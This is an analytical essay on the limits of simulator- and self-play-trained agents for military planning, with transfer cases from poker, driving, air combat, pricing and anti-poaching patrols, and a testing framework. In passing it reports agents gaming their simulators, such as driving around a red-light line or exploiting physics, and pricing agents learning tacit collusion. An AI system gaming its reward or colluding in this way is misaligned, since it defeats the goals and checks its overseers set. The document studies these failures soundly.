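A simulator can predict every event correctly and still recommend a bad plan because its payoffs don't match what the commander wants. Researchers call this misspecification. A score that combines several goals needs a weight for each, and the weights can decide the recommendation. Suppose plan A takes a town with probability 0.8 and loses 40% of the force, while plan B takes it with probability 0.7 and loses 10%. The score is 100 times the probability of success, minus w for each percentage point of losses. Plan A scores higher at w = 0.2 (72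 to 68), but plan B scores higher at w = 0.5 (65 to 60). Changing w doesn't change the forecasts, so checking them against real results would never reveal that w is wrong.

Simulator builders often score something that is easy to count in place of the real goal. *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* (Black and Darken, 2024) uses Atlatl, a deliberately simple combat simulator from the US Naval Postgraduate School. Atlatl scores kills, losses and control of urban areas, which represents all operations to seize and hold ground. This is reasonable for testing learning methods, which is Atlatl's purpose, but an agent trained on that score would fight for a town even if no commander needed it.

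Extra points meant to help an agent learn can also change its goal. In a second scenario, Chance and colleagues trained Red to defend a stretch of coast. A unit earned 0.5 points for each move and 5 for each attack. A win earned 100 points, plus one for every step left out of 10,800. A unit with ammunition could delay the win by one step to attack again, gaining 5 points and losing only 1, so scoring meant to encourage quick wins rewarded a longer battle. The best Red agent, which also got points for exploring, still won 85% of its campaigns. The incentive evidently didn't stop it from winning, but might have affected how it fought.

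### A reward function of 200 lines

In a German study, Möbius and colleagues, who work for Airbus and the Bundeswehr, are unusually frank about how hard it is to write down military goals. Their simulator, ReLeGSim, represents a battalion-level battle on a grid map. The attacker has to capture a target area within a time limit, and the defender has to hold it. The agent picks one of its companies, then an action such as moving, observing or requesting fire support, and then the details, such as where to move.

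The purpose is to test an operational plan before anyone carries it out, but the paper is inconsistent about who follows the plan. In the introduction, the learning agents' opponent follows it. In the later sections, the learning agents themselves may take only actions that fit it. This changes what a success rate means, because learning agents that are free to attack a fixed plan show how an adaptive enemy might defeat it, while agents bound by the plan show how well it can work against one particular opponent.

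At first, the agent earned a small reward for each step towards the target and lost a little for each step away. Capturing the target earned a large reward, which was larger if more of the agent's units survived. This didn't make the agent follow a plan, so the team added rewards for staying near the assigned route and penalties for leaving it. The reward function grew to more than 200 lines of code and became hard to understand and maintain. Its parts also conflicted. For example, an agent that avoids losses may not press an attack hard enough to take the target.

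The team then replaced these incentives with hard limits, a technique known as action masking. If a company has orders to follow a route, the program removes every move off that route. This let the team return to a simpler reward for achieving the mission. Möbius and colleagues report that masking worked and the earlier incentives had not, but they give no measurements of the difference.

The paper acknowledges that masking, which keeps an agent on its route, also stops it from stepping around an ambush or using an unexpected gap. Real officers do both, so a plan might fail in ReLeGSim but succeed under a sensible commander. The team partly makes up for this by first training an agent without any plan. Human planners can then use heatmaps of where that agent moves and fights to find possible routes.

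Training had 14 levels of difficulty, numbered 0 to 13. The lowest had one attacker and no defenders, and the highest had up to seven units on each side. Reaching the final level took 12 days on one high-end graphics card and 60 processors. To evaluate a plan, the team runs it many times from different starting conditions and records the mission success rate, losses and duration. The paper reports mission success and the condition of both forces at each level, and compares three plans.

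All these results come from ReLeGSim. Möbius and colleagues say its situations closely mimic real engagements, but they report no comparison with exercises or operations. Errors that affect all three plans equally would not change their ranking, but errors are less likely to affect the plans equally if one relies on something the others don't, such as hidden movement through a forest.

### The record of combat models

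Whether a trained agent's plan would work therefore depends partly on the accuracy of combat models, which military analysts have worried about for decades. In 1975 John Stockfisch of RAND, an American research organisation, called for a major shift of talent from building models to empirical work (recounted in The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle*, 2017). In 1980 the US government's audit office, GAO, described the scientific understanding of conventional war as "in a relatively primitive state".

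The best-known critique is Davis and Blumenthal's *The Base of Sand Problem* (1991), a RAND paper for the Defense Department. They argued that the department was building increasingly elaborate models without doing enough research on how combat works. Adding detail doesn't fix this, because a model that tracks every tank needs more numbers than one that tracks whole divisions, and someone may have to guess many of them.

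The Dupuy Institute argued in 2017 that the problem remained. The institute specialises in the historical combat data that it says modellers neglect, so it has a stake in the argument. The analysts Jonathan Alt, Christopher Morey and Larry Larimer published a partial rebuttal in the military operations research magazine *Phalanx* in 2018.

The sand includes the basic equations for losses. In many models these go back to the engineer Frederick Lanchester, who proposed more than one law during the First World War. Under his square law, each side's losses per hour are proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. Under his linear law, two equally good forces lose soldiers at the same rate regardless of their numbers. Suppose that 1,000 attackers face 1,200 defenders of equal quality, who are split into two groups of 600:

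| | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers fight both groups at once | Defenders win with 663 left | Defenders win with 200 left |
| Attackers fight one group, then the other | Attackers win with 529 left | Defenders win with 200 left |

An agent that trains under the square law will learn to attack the groups one at a time and will forecast a victory, but the same plan ends in defeat under the linear law. Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes compared several such laws with daily records from two Second World War battles in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (2004). None of the basic laws fitted well, and none was consistently better than the others, so a planner can't use those records to choose between the rows of the table.

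Complete models have been tested against historical battles, but the results need careful interpretation. In 1997 Christopher Lawrence of The Dupuy Institute described a test of the institute's own model, the TNDM, on battalion-level battles from the First World War onwards. The analysts first ran each battle with troops of equal quality on both sides. They used the result to work out what difference in quality would have matched history, then ran the battle again with that difference. Lawrence stresses that they made no other adjustments. Only the first run tests prediction, because the second uses the known outcome. A fairer test would estimate an army's quality from some of its battles and use that estimate to predict the others.

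The 1991 Gulf War provided a rare test of forecasts published before a war. In December 1990, Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution used a combat model to estimate that the United States would suffer about 3,000 to 16,000 casualties, including roughly 1,000 to 4,000 deaths. About 150 Americans died in action and fewer than 500 were wounded. Even the low end of his range was about five times the actual casualties and seven times the actual deaths. The political scientist John Mearsheimer, who relied more on the weakness of Iraq's army than on a detailed model, expected fewer than 1,000 American deaths.

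One war can't show how accurate combat models generally are, and forecasters were right that the American-led coalition would win. Part of the error came from predicting the opponent's behavior rather than the mechanics of battle. After more than five weeks of bombing, many Iraqi soldiers fled or surrendered instead of fighting. A self-play agent would have made the same mistake, because its simulated Iraqi army would have kept fighting as long as fighting raised its payoff.

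### Training on many versions of the simulator

A common remedy is to vary the simulator during training, which robotics researchers call domain randomization. At the start of each game, the program draws uncertain numbers, such as the range of a radar or the speed of a truck, from a range of plausible values. The agent learns a policy π that maximises

the average of V(π, ξ) over the draws of ξ

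where ξ is one set of drawn numbers and V(π, ξ) is the policy's value in that version of the simulator. An agent can no longer rely on a trick that works only for one exact value.

The North/South game shows how much this can help. Say that the builders don't know whether an attack on the open northern road succeeds with probability 0.9 or 0.7, so they use each value in half of the games. Neither side can see which value applies. In equilibrium, the attacker now goes North a third of the time:

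| Real chance on the open northern road | Trained on 0.9 only | Trained on both values | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.480 | 0.467 | 0.480 |
| 0.7 | 0.420 | 0.433 | 0.450 |

Each number is the attacker's chance of success against the most damaging defender. Randomizing lowers this chance by 1.3 points if the original number was right and raises it by 1.3 points if the original number was too high.

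This protection covers only the numbers the builders vary, and only within the ranges they choose. If the real chance on the northern road is 0.4, training on 0.7 and 0.9 gives no assurance. Very wide ranges can make an agent too cautious, because it prepares for conditions that never occur. The average win rate also depends on how often each version comes up in training, so a planner learns more from the spread of results across versions than from the average.

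Randomization can't repair a rule that is wrong in every version of a simulator, or supply one that is missing. Baker and colleagues varied the number of players, the boxes and the layout of the rooms from game to game. Box surfing appeared anyway, because the faulty rule for movement was the same in every game. When they reduced the variation, fewer new strategies emerged, so varying a simulator may even help agents discover some of its flaws. The trials with real vehicles in the next section better show how much randomization helps in practice.

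### Estimating how wrong the simulator is

Instead of hoping that the true values lie somewhere in a range, statisticians can model the simulator's error directly. Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed the standard method in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001). They write a real observation z as

z = ρ η(x, θ) + δ(x) + e

Here x stands for the known conditions, such as terrain and weather, and θ for the simulator's uncertain settings. The simulator's output is η(x, θ), which ρ rescales, and e is the measurement error. The discrepancy, δ(x), is the error that would remain even with the best settings. (This δ is unrelated to the one in the simulation lemma.) The method estimates θ and δ together from real observations and includes the uncertainty about both in the forecast.

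Without a discrepancy term, analysts tend to adjust the settings until the simulator matches the data. If the simulator leaves out fuel shortages, for example, they might match a real tank column's slow advance by making the tanks slower. The simulator would then predict too slow an advance over a short distance, where fuel isn't a problem.

In a simplified example, a simulator overestimated the speed of advance in six exercises by 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6 km per day. It now predicts 20 km per day for a similar operation. If the error doesn't depend on the conditions, subtracting the average error of 4 km per day gives a corrected forecast of 16 km per day, with a 95% range from about 12 to 20. The range is wide because there were only six exercises.

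The correction is only as good as the real observations used to estimate it. In conditions unlike any of the exercises, the estimate of δ falls back on the analysts' initial assumptions. Several combinations of settings and discrepancy may also fit the data equally well. Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan showed in *Learning about Physical Parameters* (2014) that the method can then give confident but wrong estimates of the settings, unless the analysts have realistic prior knowledge of the discrepancy. The method's predictions were much more reliable within the range of the data than outside it.

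The simulator's error is harder to estimate when a trained agent does the planning, because the agent's best plans may be ones that no army has tried. Analysts can learn little about the error for a plan like that from six exercises with ordinary attacks. For the outcome of a whole war, there may be no comparable observation, and the discrepancy term is then mostly the analysts' judgement of how wrong their simulator could be.

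## What happened when trained agents left the simulator

A few trained agents have faced opponents or conditions from outside their simulators. Poker is the simplest case, because a card room uses the same rules as the simulator, only the opponents are new, and chips measure the payoff exactly.

### Poker against professionals

*Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes Libratus, a program for two-player Texas hold'em with no limit on bet size. Libratus learned its basic strategy by playing against itself with a form of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). The full game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so Libratus solved a simplified version that grouped similar hands and allowed only certain bets.

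In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in this form of poker. The professionals shared $200,000 in prize money, most of it divided according to their results. Libratus won an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand, or about 17,600 in total. The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that open a hand. Libratus also finished ahead of each professional. If the hands were independent, luck alone would produce such an overall lead only about twice in 10,000 matches.

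Self-play would not have predicted Libratus's win rate against the professionals. Two copies of Libratus that take turns in each seat break even on average, so the self-play forecast is zero. Libratus played extremely well, and it beat that forecast because the professionals made mistakes.

The simplified bets were a potential weakness because a person can bet $150 when the program has trained only on $100 and $200. In a poker game small enough to measure exploitability exactly, Brown and Sandholm removed one of the three bet sizes from the program's training. When the program treated the missing bet as a similar one from its training, its exploitability was 1.465 big blinds per hand. Computing a new response during play reduced this to 0.119.

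Libratus used the second approach in the later betting rounds but mostly rounded bets in the early ones, so each night it computed responses to some of the unfamiliar opening-round bets that the professionals had used most. It succeeded while continually correcting its strategy using data from 6,000 new hands a day. Few real conflicts would supply that much data.

Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, tested a second program, Pluribus, at tables of six. It also learned by self-play, and computing its basic strategy cost about $144 at cloud prices. CFR's equilibrium guarantee doesn't cover six players, so the researchers relied on results against people:

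| Test | Hands | Pluribus's winnings per hand | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Pluribus, five professionals | 10,000 | 0.048 big blinds | 0.025 |
| Five copies of Pluribus, one professional | 10,000 | 0.032 big blinds | 0.015 |

Thirteen professionals took turns playing against Pluribus in the first test, and two played 5,000 hands each in the second. The first result is less certain than "superhuman" suggests, since the 95% confidence interval for Pluribus's win rate runs from about −0.001 to 0.097 big blinds per hand, which includes zero. Pluribus never adapted its strategy to its opponents, and each player kept the same alias, so the professionals could track its habits. Pluribus's win rate still stayed fairly steady over the 12 days, so they apparently found no serious weakness.

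Brown and Sandholm note that programs had beaten top players at the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, but that people learned to beat those programs as they gained experience against them.

### From driving benchmarks to roads

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving policy trained at Apple in a simulator called Gigaflow. The same policy controlled every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 of them in each simulated world. The full training run covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days.

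Each road user had its own randomly chosen payoff weights for aims such as avoiding collisions and obeying red lights, and couldn't see the others' weights. Most drove sensibly, but some ran red lights and a few drove against the traffic. Training therefore included more varied behaviour than ordinary self-play would have.

The researchers then tested the policy in several simulators without further training:

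| Test | Who controlled the other vehicles | Amount of driving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | A formula, following the centre of the lane | 1,118 scenarios | 15 collisions |
| Waymax | A formula, following the paths of recorded drivers | 44,097 scenarios | 187 collisions |
| Gigaflow | Copies of the policy | Long drives | Over 3 million km between incidents |

The policy also beat the best earlier scores on the nuPlan, Waymax and CARLA benchmarks. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all 202 collisions in the table and judged that their policy could have avoided only five. They attributed most of the rest to vehicles that swerved into the car or scenarios that began with a collision. The developers made these judgements themselves, but they published videos of the incidents so that others can check them.

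Vehicles in the Gigaflow test drove 3 million km between incidents, or 17.5 years of continuous driving. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. But every vehicle in the test followed the same policy, and the researchers had set all the payoff weights to put safety first and reduced the random noise in the vehicles' movements. Like the result for partners who learned the same radio channel, this figure measures how well copies of one policy work together.

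The benchmarks test the policy in unfamiliar traffic, but only over a short total distance. Each Waymax scenario lasts about ten seconds and covers less than 100 m, so all 44,097 total less than 4,410 km. Most people would drive that far without a crash in San Francisco, where Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite a human crash rate as high as one per 24,800 km. The journeys were recorded on real roads, but the other vehicles in the test respond to the car according to a formula. The policy also receives a list of nearby objects and their positions, which a real car has to work out from cameras and other sensors. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that claims about the physical world have to wait for work on transfer from simulation to real driving.

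In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) set out to build a similar system for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. They trained it on a detailed map of the city and have so far also tested it only in simulation. On three sets of CARLA routes, their policies scored between 17 and 30 out of 100, compared with 92 to 99 for Gigaflow.

The Tartu failures don't refute the Apple result, because the Tartu models were about a tenth of the size and had much less training. Gigaflow had also trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps, which the Tartu models had never trained on. The failures still show how much can go wrong when a model moves from one simulator to another.

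The Tartu simulator, for example, enforced red lights by penalising a car for touching a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction. In about 16% of the 110 violations the researchers inspected, the car had avoided the line by driving around it in the oncoming lane. Most of the other violations occurred because the two simulators defined a violation differently. If a car had already crossed the line when the light turned red, the Tartu simulator did not penalise it, but CARLA counted a violation unless the car was fully inside the junction.

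The policy's right-of-way habits would be more dangerous around people. In 63 tests, one car approached a junction on the main road and another approached from a side road with a stop line. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the stop lines changed who gave way in only one test. Self-play had evidently produced a convention that works between copies of the policy, but a human driver on the main road expects the other car to wait. *SPACeR* (2025) names such divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play drivers on real roads.

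Sisask and colleagues conclude that their collision rates are too high for real traffic. Neither their paper nor Apple's reports any driving on a road, so Gigaflow's safety there remains unmeasured.

It's also unclear how much self-play contributed to the benchmark scores. *CaRL* (2025) describes a policy trained without self-play that scored 93.1 on nuPlan, compared with Gigaflow's 93.8. It used a thousandth of the training data, but a similar amount of total compute. In six tests, *DriveZero* (2026) found no consistent advantage for self-play over training a single car among recorded and scripted traffic.

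### Air combat

In August 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between programs that flew simulated F-16 fighters. Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted the final, reports that the winning program, built by Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the runner-up, from Lockheed Martin, which beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course by the same score.

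Each score comes from five fights against one person. The simulator modelled the aircraft in detail but simplified the combat. A plane damaged its opponent by keeping it within a narrow cone ahead of its nose, 500 to 3,000 feet away, without having to fire a gun or hit anything. The simulator also gave the programs the opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, with no sensor errors. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme at DARPA, told Fortune (2020), "We pilots never trust anything that's in simulation and modeling alone."

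The Lockheed Martin result is only indirect evidence about self-play. Pope and colleagues trained three flying policies separately, with rewards based on expert knowledge, and then trained a fourth policy to choose among them.

DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports the first flights of such software in a real aircraft, in December 2022. The plane was the X-62A, an F-16 that the Air Force had modified to test flight software. According to DefenseScoop (2024), the project's teams made 21 test flights by September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that work. The move from simulated to real flight therefore took a lot of engineering, though the line count doesn't separate changes to the agents from changes to the systems around them.

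The flights ended with mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a person. Edwards Air Force Base says the teams began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots aboard the X-62A never had to take over, according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*.

The X-62A's test dogfights are good evidence that learned software can fly a fighter safely under supervision. They don't show how well it would do in combat, because officials declined to say who won and published no predicted win rate to compare with the result. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, points out that the X-62A lacks real-world sensors and has not faced uncooperative adversaries or contested conditions.

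Drone racing gives a clearer record of wins and losses. *Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Elia Kaufmann, Leonard Bauersfeld and colleagues, describes a racing drone called Swift. Swift learned by flying alone in a simulator, rather than through self-play. The researchers then recorded real flights, used them to estimate the simulator's errors, and trained the policy further in a simulation that accounted for those errors.

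Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Four of its ten losses involved a collision with the opponent, and it had never had to avoid an opponent in training. The correction worked because a race lasts under a minute and the researchers could fly the same course repeatedly.

### Prices and auctions

Economists study markets using learning agents as simulated firms. The best-known experiment is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues. In each period, two simulated firms see the previous period's prices and each choose a price from a list of 15. Each firm keeps a table of how profitable each price has been in each situation. The firms use the same algorithm but learn separately, so the setup closely resembles self-play.

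The researchers measured how far profits rose above the competitive level:

profit gain = (π − π_N)/(π_M − π_N)

The profit gain measures how far the firms' average profit rises from its level in the equilibrium of a single period (0%) towards what they would earn if they set prices together as a monopoly (100%). If competing firms earned 100 and a monopoly would earn them 150, a gain of 85% would mean a profit of 142.5. In the main set-up, the average gain was about 85%, although the firms had no instructions to cooperate and no way to communicate. When the researchers forced one firm to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

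The experiment suggests that pricing software could learn to keep prices high in real markets. Other economists have raised several objections:

- Learning took about 850,000 periods on average. A firm that changed its price every hour would need 97 years.
- A firm could train its software in a simulator first, but its rivals' software would come from different training. Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn tested this in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), and the high prices consistently broke down when agents met rivals they hadn't trained with.
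- The result depends on the algorithm. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices came much closer to the competitive level when agents also learned from the profits that other prices would have earned.

The field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues studied its effect on profit margins in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They found no overall increase at stations without a local competitor. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software, but they increased by 28% when both did, according to the 2020 working paper. The increase began about a year after adoption, which is consistent with the programs gradually learning not to undercut each other.

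The economists couldn't see which stations used the software, which is an important gap in the study. They inferred it from sudden shifts in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes. They tried to account for other differences between stations by using the adoption rate across each station's brand.

Even if those inferences are right, nobody outside the companies knows how the software worked or whether it learned by trial and error. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay showed in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023) that simple rules for responding quickly to a rival can raise prices without learned collusion. So although the German data match the direction of Calvano's forecast, they don't test the simulated agents that produced it.

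Auction designers have a more practical use for such simulations. Governments often sell radio spectrum in clock auctions, in which prices rise from round to round until bidders no longer want more licences than are for sale. *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Greg d'Eon, Neil Newman and Kevin Leyton-Brown, compared two versions of the rules using simulated bidders that learned against one another. The rule change altered the bidders' behaviour in complex ways and produced substantially different results.

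D'Eon and colleagues warn that learning can settle on several equilibria and that it is hard to verify whether it has settled at all. Their comparison gives regulators reason to examine a rule closely before using it. No one has tested whether real bidders would react the same way, and a test would be difficult because a country may hold only one large spectrum auction in several years.

### Patrols against poachers

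Rangers in a national park face a version of the North/South game. They can patrol only a small part of the park, and poachers can set snares elsewhere. Fei Fang, Milind Tambe and colleagues developed PAWS, a program that recommends patrol routes. Its early versions combined game theory with a quantal-response model of poachers, and later versions predict poaching from the rangers' records. PAWS does not learn by self-play.

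*Deploying PAWS* (2016) describes trials in Malaysia, where the first problem was that the early routes took too little account of hills. A few days of walking revealed this. A route that no one can follow is another example of an action that exists only in the simulator. The developers rebuilt the planner around ridges and streams that rangers could walk along.

Shahrzad Gholami, Benjamin Ford and colleagues later tested the model's poaching predictions in a five-month trial in Uganda, reported in *Taking It for a Test Drive* (2017). Rangers patrolled more than 450 km² of the Queen Elizabeth Protected Area. They found more snares and snared animals where the model had predicted a lot of poaching than where it had predicted little.

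Lily Xu, Gholami and colleagues reported further trials in *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2020), at Murchison Falls in Uganda and Srepok in Cambodia. The rangers weren't told which areas the model had rated high-risk, so the ratings couldn't lead them to search harder there. They again found more signs of poaching in the high-risk areas.

Unlike most cases here, these trials made a forecast in advance and tested it in the real setting. But they mostly tested whether the model could rank areas by risk, not whether its probabilities were accurate.

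The records are also biased, because rangers find only some of the snares and only in the places they visit. If they miss a snare, the area looks safe. Poachers may also move once patrols change, and a trial of a few months may end before they do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Security Games with Real-Time Information* (2019) describes a method based on PSRO in which simulated rangers and poachers learn against each other, so the poachers do adapt, but the paper tests it only in simulation.

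### Good play and accurate forecasts

The cases differ in how closely the rules matched the simulator, how soon the results came in, how well anyone could measure the payoff, and whether opponents had a chance to adapt:

| Case | Match with the simulator's rules | Time to a result | Payoff | Opponents' chance to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | Exact | Minutes | Chips | Up to 20 days |
| Driving benchmarks | Partial | Seconds | Collisions and a composite score | None, since formulas controlled most traffic |
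| X-62A flights | Good for flight, poor for sensors and weapons | Minutes | No published score | A few engagements |
| Petrol prices | Unknown | About a year | Profit margins | Years |
| Poaching patrols | No simulated battle to match | Months | Snares found, not snares set | Months |

Poker has the strongest evidence on every point. A program could play thousands of hands a day under exact rules, and the professionals had money at stake and time to look for its weaknesses. A military campaign, by contrast, has uncertain rules and may take months to produce results. Its leaders may disagree about what counts as success, and the enemy will try to adapt.

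Fast feedback seems to have mattered as much as exact rules. The Swift team started with an imperfect simulator and corrected it with real flights. The X-62A teams rewrote software between flights, and the PAWS developers changed their patrol routes after rangers had walked them. None of these groups got everything right in simulation, but they could try again without losing much, which a commander planning an invasion can't do.

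Nearly all of this evidence concerns how well an agent performed. To test a forecast, someone has to record it before the trial and compare it with the result. Libratus and Pluribus won, but no one published a predicted margin for either match. Gigaflow's 3 million km figure has no corresponding result from real roads, and DARPA released neither predicted nor actual win rates for the X-62A. The Slay the Spire 2 agents came close to their expected number of wins on a livestream, but they were playing the game they had trained on.

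Of the field cases, only the poaching trials clearly compared predictions made in advance with what people later found. The German petrol study checked the direction of an effect after the fact, and how the software worked is unknown. Neither case involved a program known to have learned by self-play. None of the trials compared a self-play program's stated chance of success with how often it succeeded outside its simulator.

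## How to assess a system before relying on its plans

A staff that wants to use a self-play program for planning has no published track record to consult, so it has to test the program itself. An assessment can follow eight steps:

1. Write down the exact claim and the decision it will affect.
2. Choose a simple baseline for the system to beat.
3. Check the code.
4. Compare the simulator with real data that nobody used to tune it.
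5. Train exploiters against the plan, and repeat the training from different random starting points.
6. Test the plan against people.
7. Compare forecasts with real or historical outcomes.
8. Decide what the staff may use the system for.

The early steps cost little, and a failure at one of them can spare the staff the expense of the later ones.

### The claim and the baseline

Suppose the system gives a plan for crossing a river an 80% chance of success. To test this estimate, the staff has to say what counts as success, by when, under which conditions and against whom. For example, Blue might have to hold both bridges within 48 hours, with at least 70% of its vehicles left, against a Red brigade that has air cover.

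The staff should also write down how it would act on the answer. If it would cross at any probability above 50%, it doesn't need to know whether the real figure is 70% or 80%. It does need to know if it would wait for reinforcements at anything below 75%, and finding out will take far more testing.

A baseline shows whether the system adds anything. If 78% of similar crossings in past exercises succeeded, a forecast of 80% adds little. Another useful baseline is an experienced planner's estimate, made before seeing the system's. A third is the simulator's result against a scripted opponent, which shows how much the learned opponent changes the outcome.

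### The code and the simulator

DoD Instruction 5000.61 (2024), from the US defence department, separates three checks. Verification means checking that a model matches its developers' description and specifications. Validation means determining how accurately the model represents the real world for a specific intended use. Accreditation is the official certification that the model is acceptable for that use.

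The staff can start verifying a self-play system with games that have known answers. Given the North/South table, the training program should return an attacker who goes North about 30% of the time, a defender who guards North about 60% of the time, and a value of 0.48. If the two sides in a scenario have identical forces and positions, swapping their names shouldn't change the result. The staff can also vary each setting in turn and check whether the output changes, which is how Vidra and colleagues found the setting that their program never used.

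Language models need this kind of check as well. In the 2025 experiment at the NATO Joint Warfare Centre, AI players first ran a complete game of the wargame Frontlines of Rasputitsa by themselves. They told a coherent story but made critical procedural errors. A staff that read only the AI's account of the game might have missed those errors. In the second phase, people played with AI help, and the AI was good at teaching the rules but less accurate at applying them. For the third phase, the centre supplied the rules in a structured format, and compliance improved significantly, though the centre published no figures.

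The key requirement for validation is fresh data. DoD's manual on simulation for operational and live-fire testing (2024) forbids validating a model on data that its developers used to create, fit or train it. The manual covers tests of equipment that the department is buying, not campaign plans, but the same reasoning applies. A staff with records from 12 exercises might tune the simulator on eight and predict the other four. It should not split any exercise between the two groups, because two hours from the same exercise share weather, terrain and commanders, and a simulator tuned on one hour will predict the next too easily.

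Validating a model's data on enemy equipment doesn't show that its simulated enemy makes realistic decisions. The 2024 instruction makes the Defense Intelligence Agency the final authority on how American models represent foreign forces. The agency may well know the range of a Red tank, but in a self-play system, training determines when Red fires. An earlier RAND study of military models listed simulated command decisions among the areas where evaluation had received too little attention.

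Practice can be much looser than the rules. The Dupuy Institute's *face validation* (2019) describes a shortcut in which one or more knowledgeable or senior people say whether the model looks good. The writer had conducted five validation-like exercises but had never seen a report on a face validation, and called validation reports of any kind pretty rare.

More simulated runs can't replace real data. The standard error of a success rate p after n independent runs is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest when p is 50%. After 10,000 runs it is at most half a percentage point. If the simulator reports 80% but the real rate is 60%, more runs affect only the sampling error:

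| Simulated runs | Standard error | Error caused by the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 points | 20 points |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 20 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04 points | 20 points |

A briefing slide that gives the result as "80%, plus or minus 0.8" would correctly report the simulator's sampling error but badly understate the uncertainty about the actual crossing. DoD's manual also distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which shrinks with more samples, from systematic uncertainty, which doesn't, and requires estimates of both.

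### Exploiters, repeated training and people

The staff should decide in advance how many exploiters and repeated training runs to use and how long each will train, since an exploiter that trains for only an afternoon may miss a weakness. If one training run in five would recommend a different plan, five runs have a 67% chance of including at least one that does, and 14 runs have a 96% chance.

Human opponents can try ideas that didn't come up in the system's training. They should have time to practise and access to records of the system's earlier games, which is how an expert learned to beat KataGo.

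One win or loss against human players is weak evidence about a plan. The preprint *Might Wargaming be Another Instance* (Ellison and Shepherd, 2024) argues that success in a wargame can't establish that a decision was sound, partly because chance often affects the outcome. A staff can learn more from each game by recording the system's forecast of every major Red decision and comparing it with what the human players do. A game with 30 such decisions gives 30 checks on the opponent model, although the checks aren't independent.

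### Twenty exercises

Now suppose the staff runs 20 field exercises of the crossing plan and 12 succeed. The observed rate is 60%, well below the forecast of 80%. The Clopper–Pearson interval is a common way to express the uncertainty. At the 95% level, it contains every success rate that would produce 12 or fewer successes at least 2.5% of the time and 12 or more at least 2.5% of the time. Here it runs from about 36% to 81%, so the staff can't reject the forecast based on these exercises.

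The result is borderline. If the real rate were 80%, 12 or fewer successes would happen about 3% of the time, and another standard method gives an interval with an upper limit of 78%. The staff should therefore choose its method before the exercises, so that nobody can pick the answer they prefer afterwards. The trial can't rule out a success rate of 40% either, and at that rate the plan would usually fail.

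Twenty exercises were too few from the start. Even if the real rate is 60%, a trial of that size has only about a 40% chance of rejecting a forecast of 80%. The number needed is roughly

n = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is the forecast and p₁ is the real rate. The 1.96 corresponds to a 95% interval, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the error. For 80% and 60% the formula gives 36, and an exact calculation raises this to 41:

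| Real success rate | Exercises needed to test a forecast of 80% |
|---|---|
| 60% | 41 |
| 70% | About 140 |
| 75% | About 530 |

DoD's manual calls for a power analysis before testing begins. This calculation can show that a planned trial has little chance of answering the question.

These numbers assume that the exercises are independent. Suppose four brigades each run ten exercises, and the results within a brigade have a correlation of 0.2 because some brigades are better than others. The 40 exercises then carry about as much information as 14 independent ones (40/(1 + 9 × 0.2)).

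The exercises don't all have to use the same plan. If the system gives ten plans a 90% chance of success and ten others a 70% chance, it predicts 16 successes in total, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Twelve successes would be 2.3 standard deviations below the prediction. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the total, so the staff should also use the calibration scores described earlier. Exercises without live fire or a frightened enemy are also only simulations of combat.

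### Combining simulated and real trials

Robotics researchers face a milder version of this problem. Simulated trials take little human effort, but a person has to spend time setting up, running and scoring each real one. Most studies report success rates from only 20 to 40 real trials, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025).

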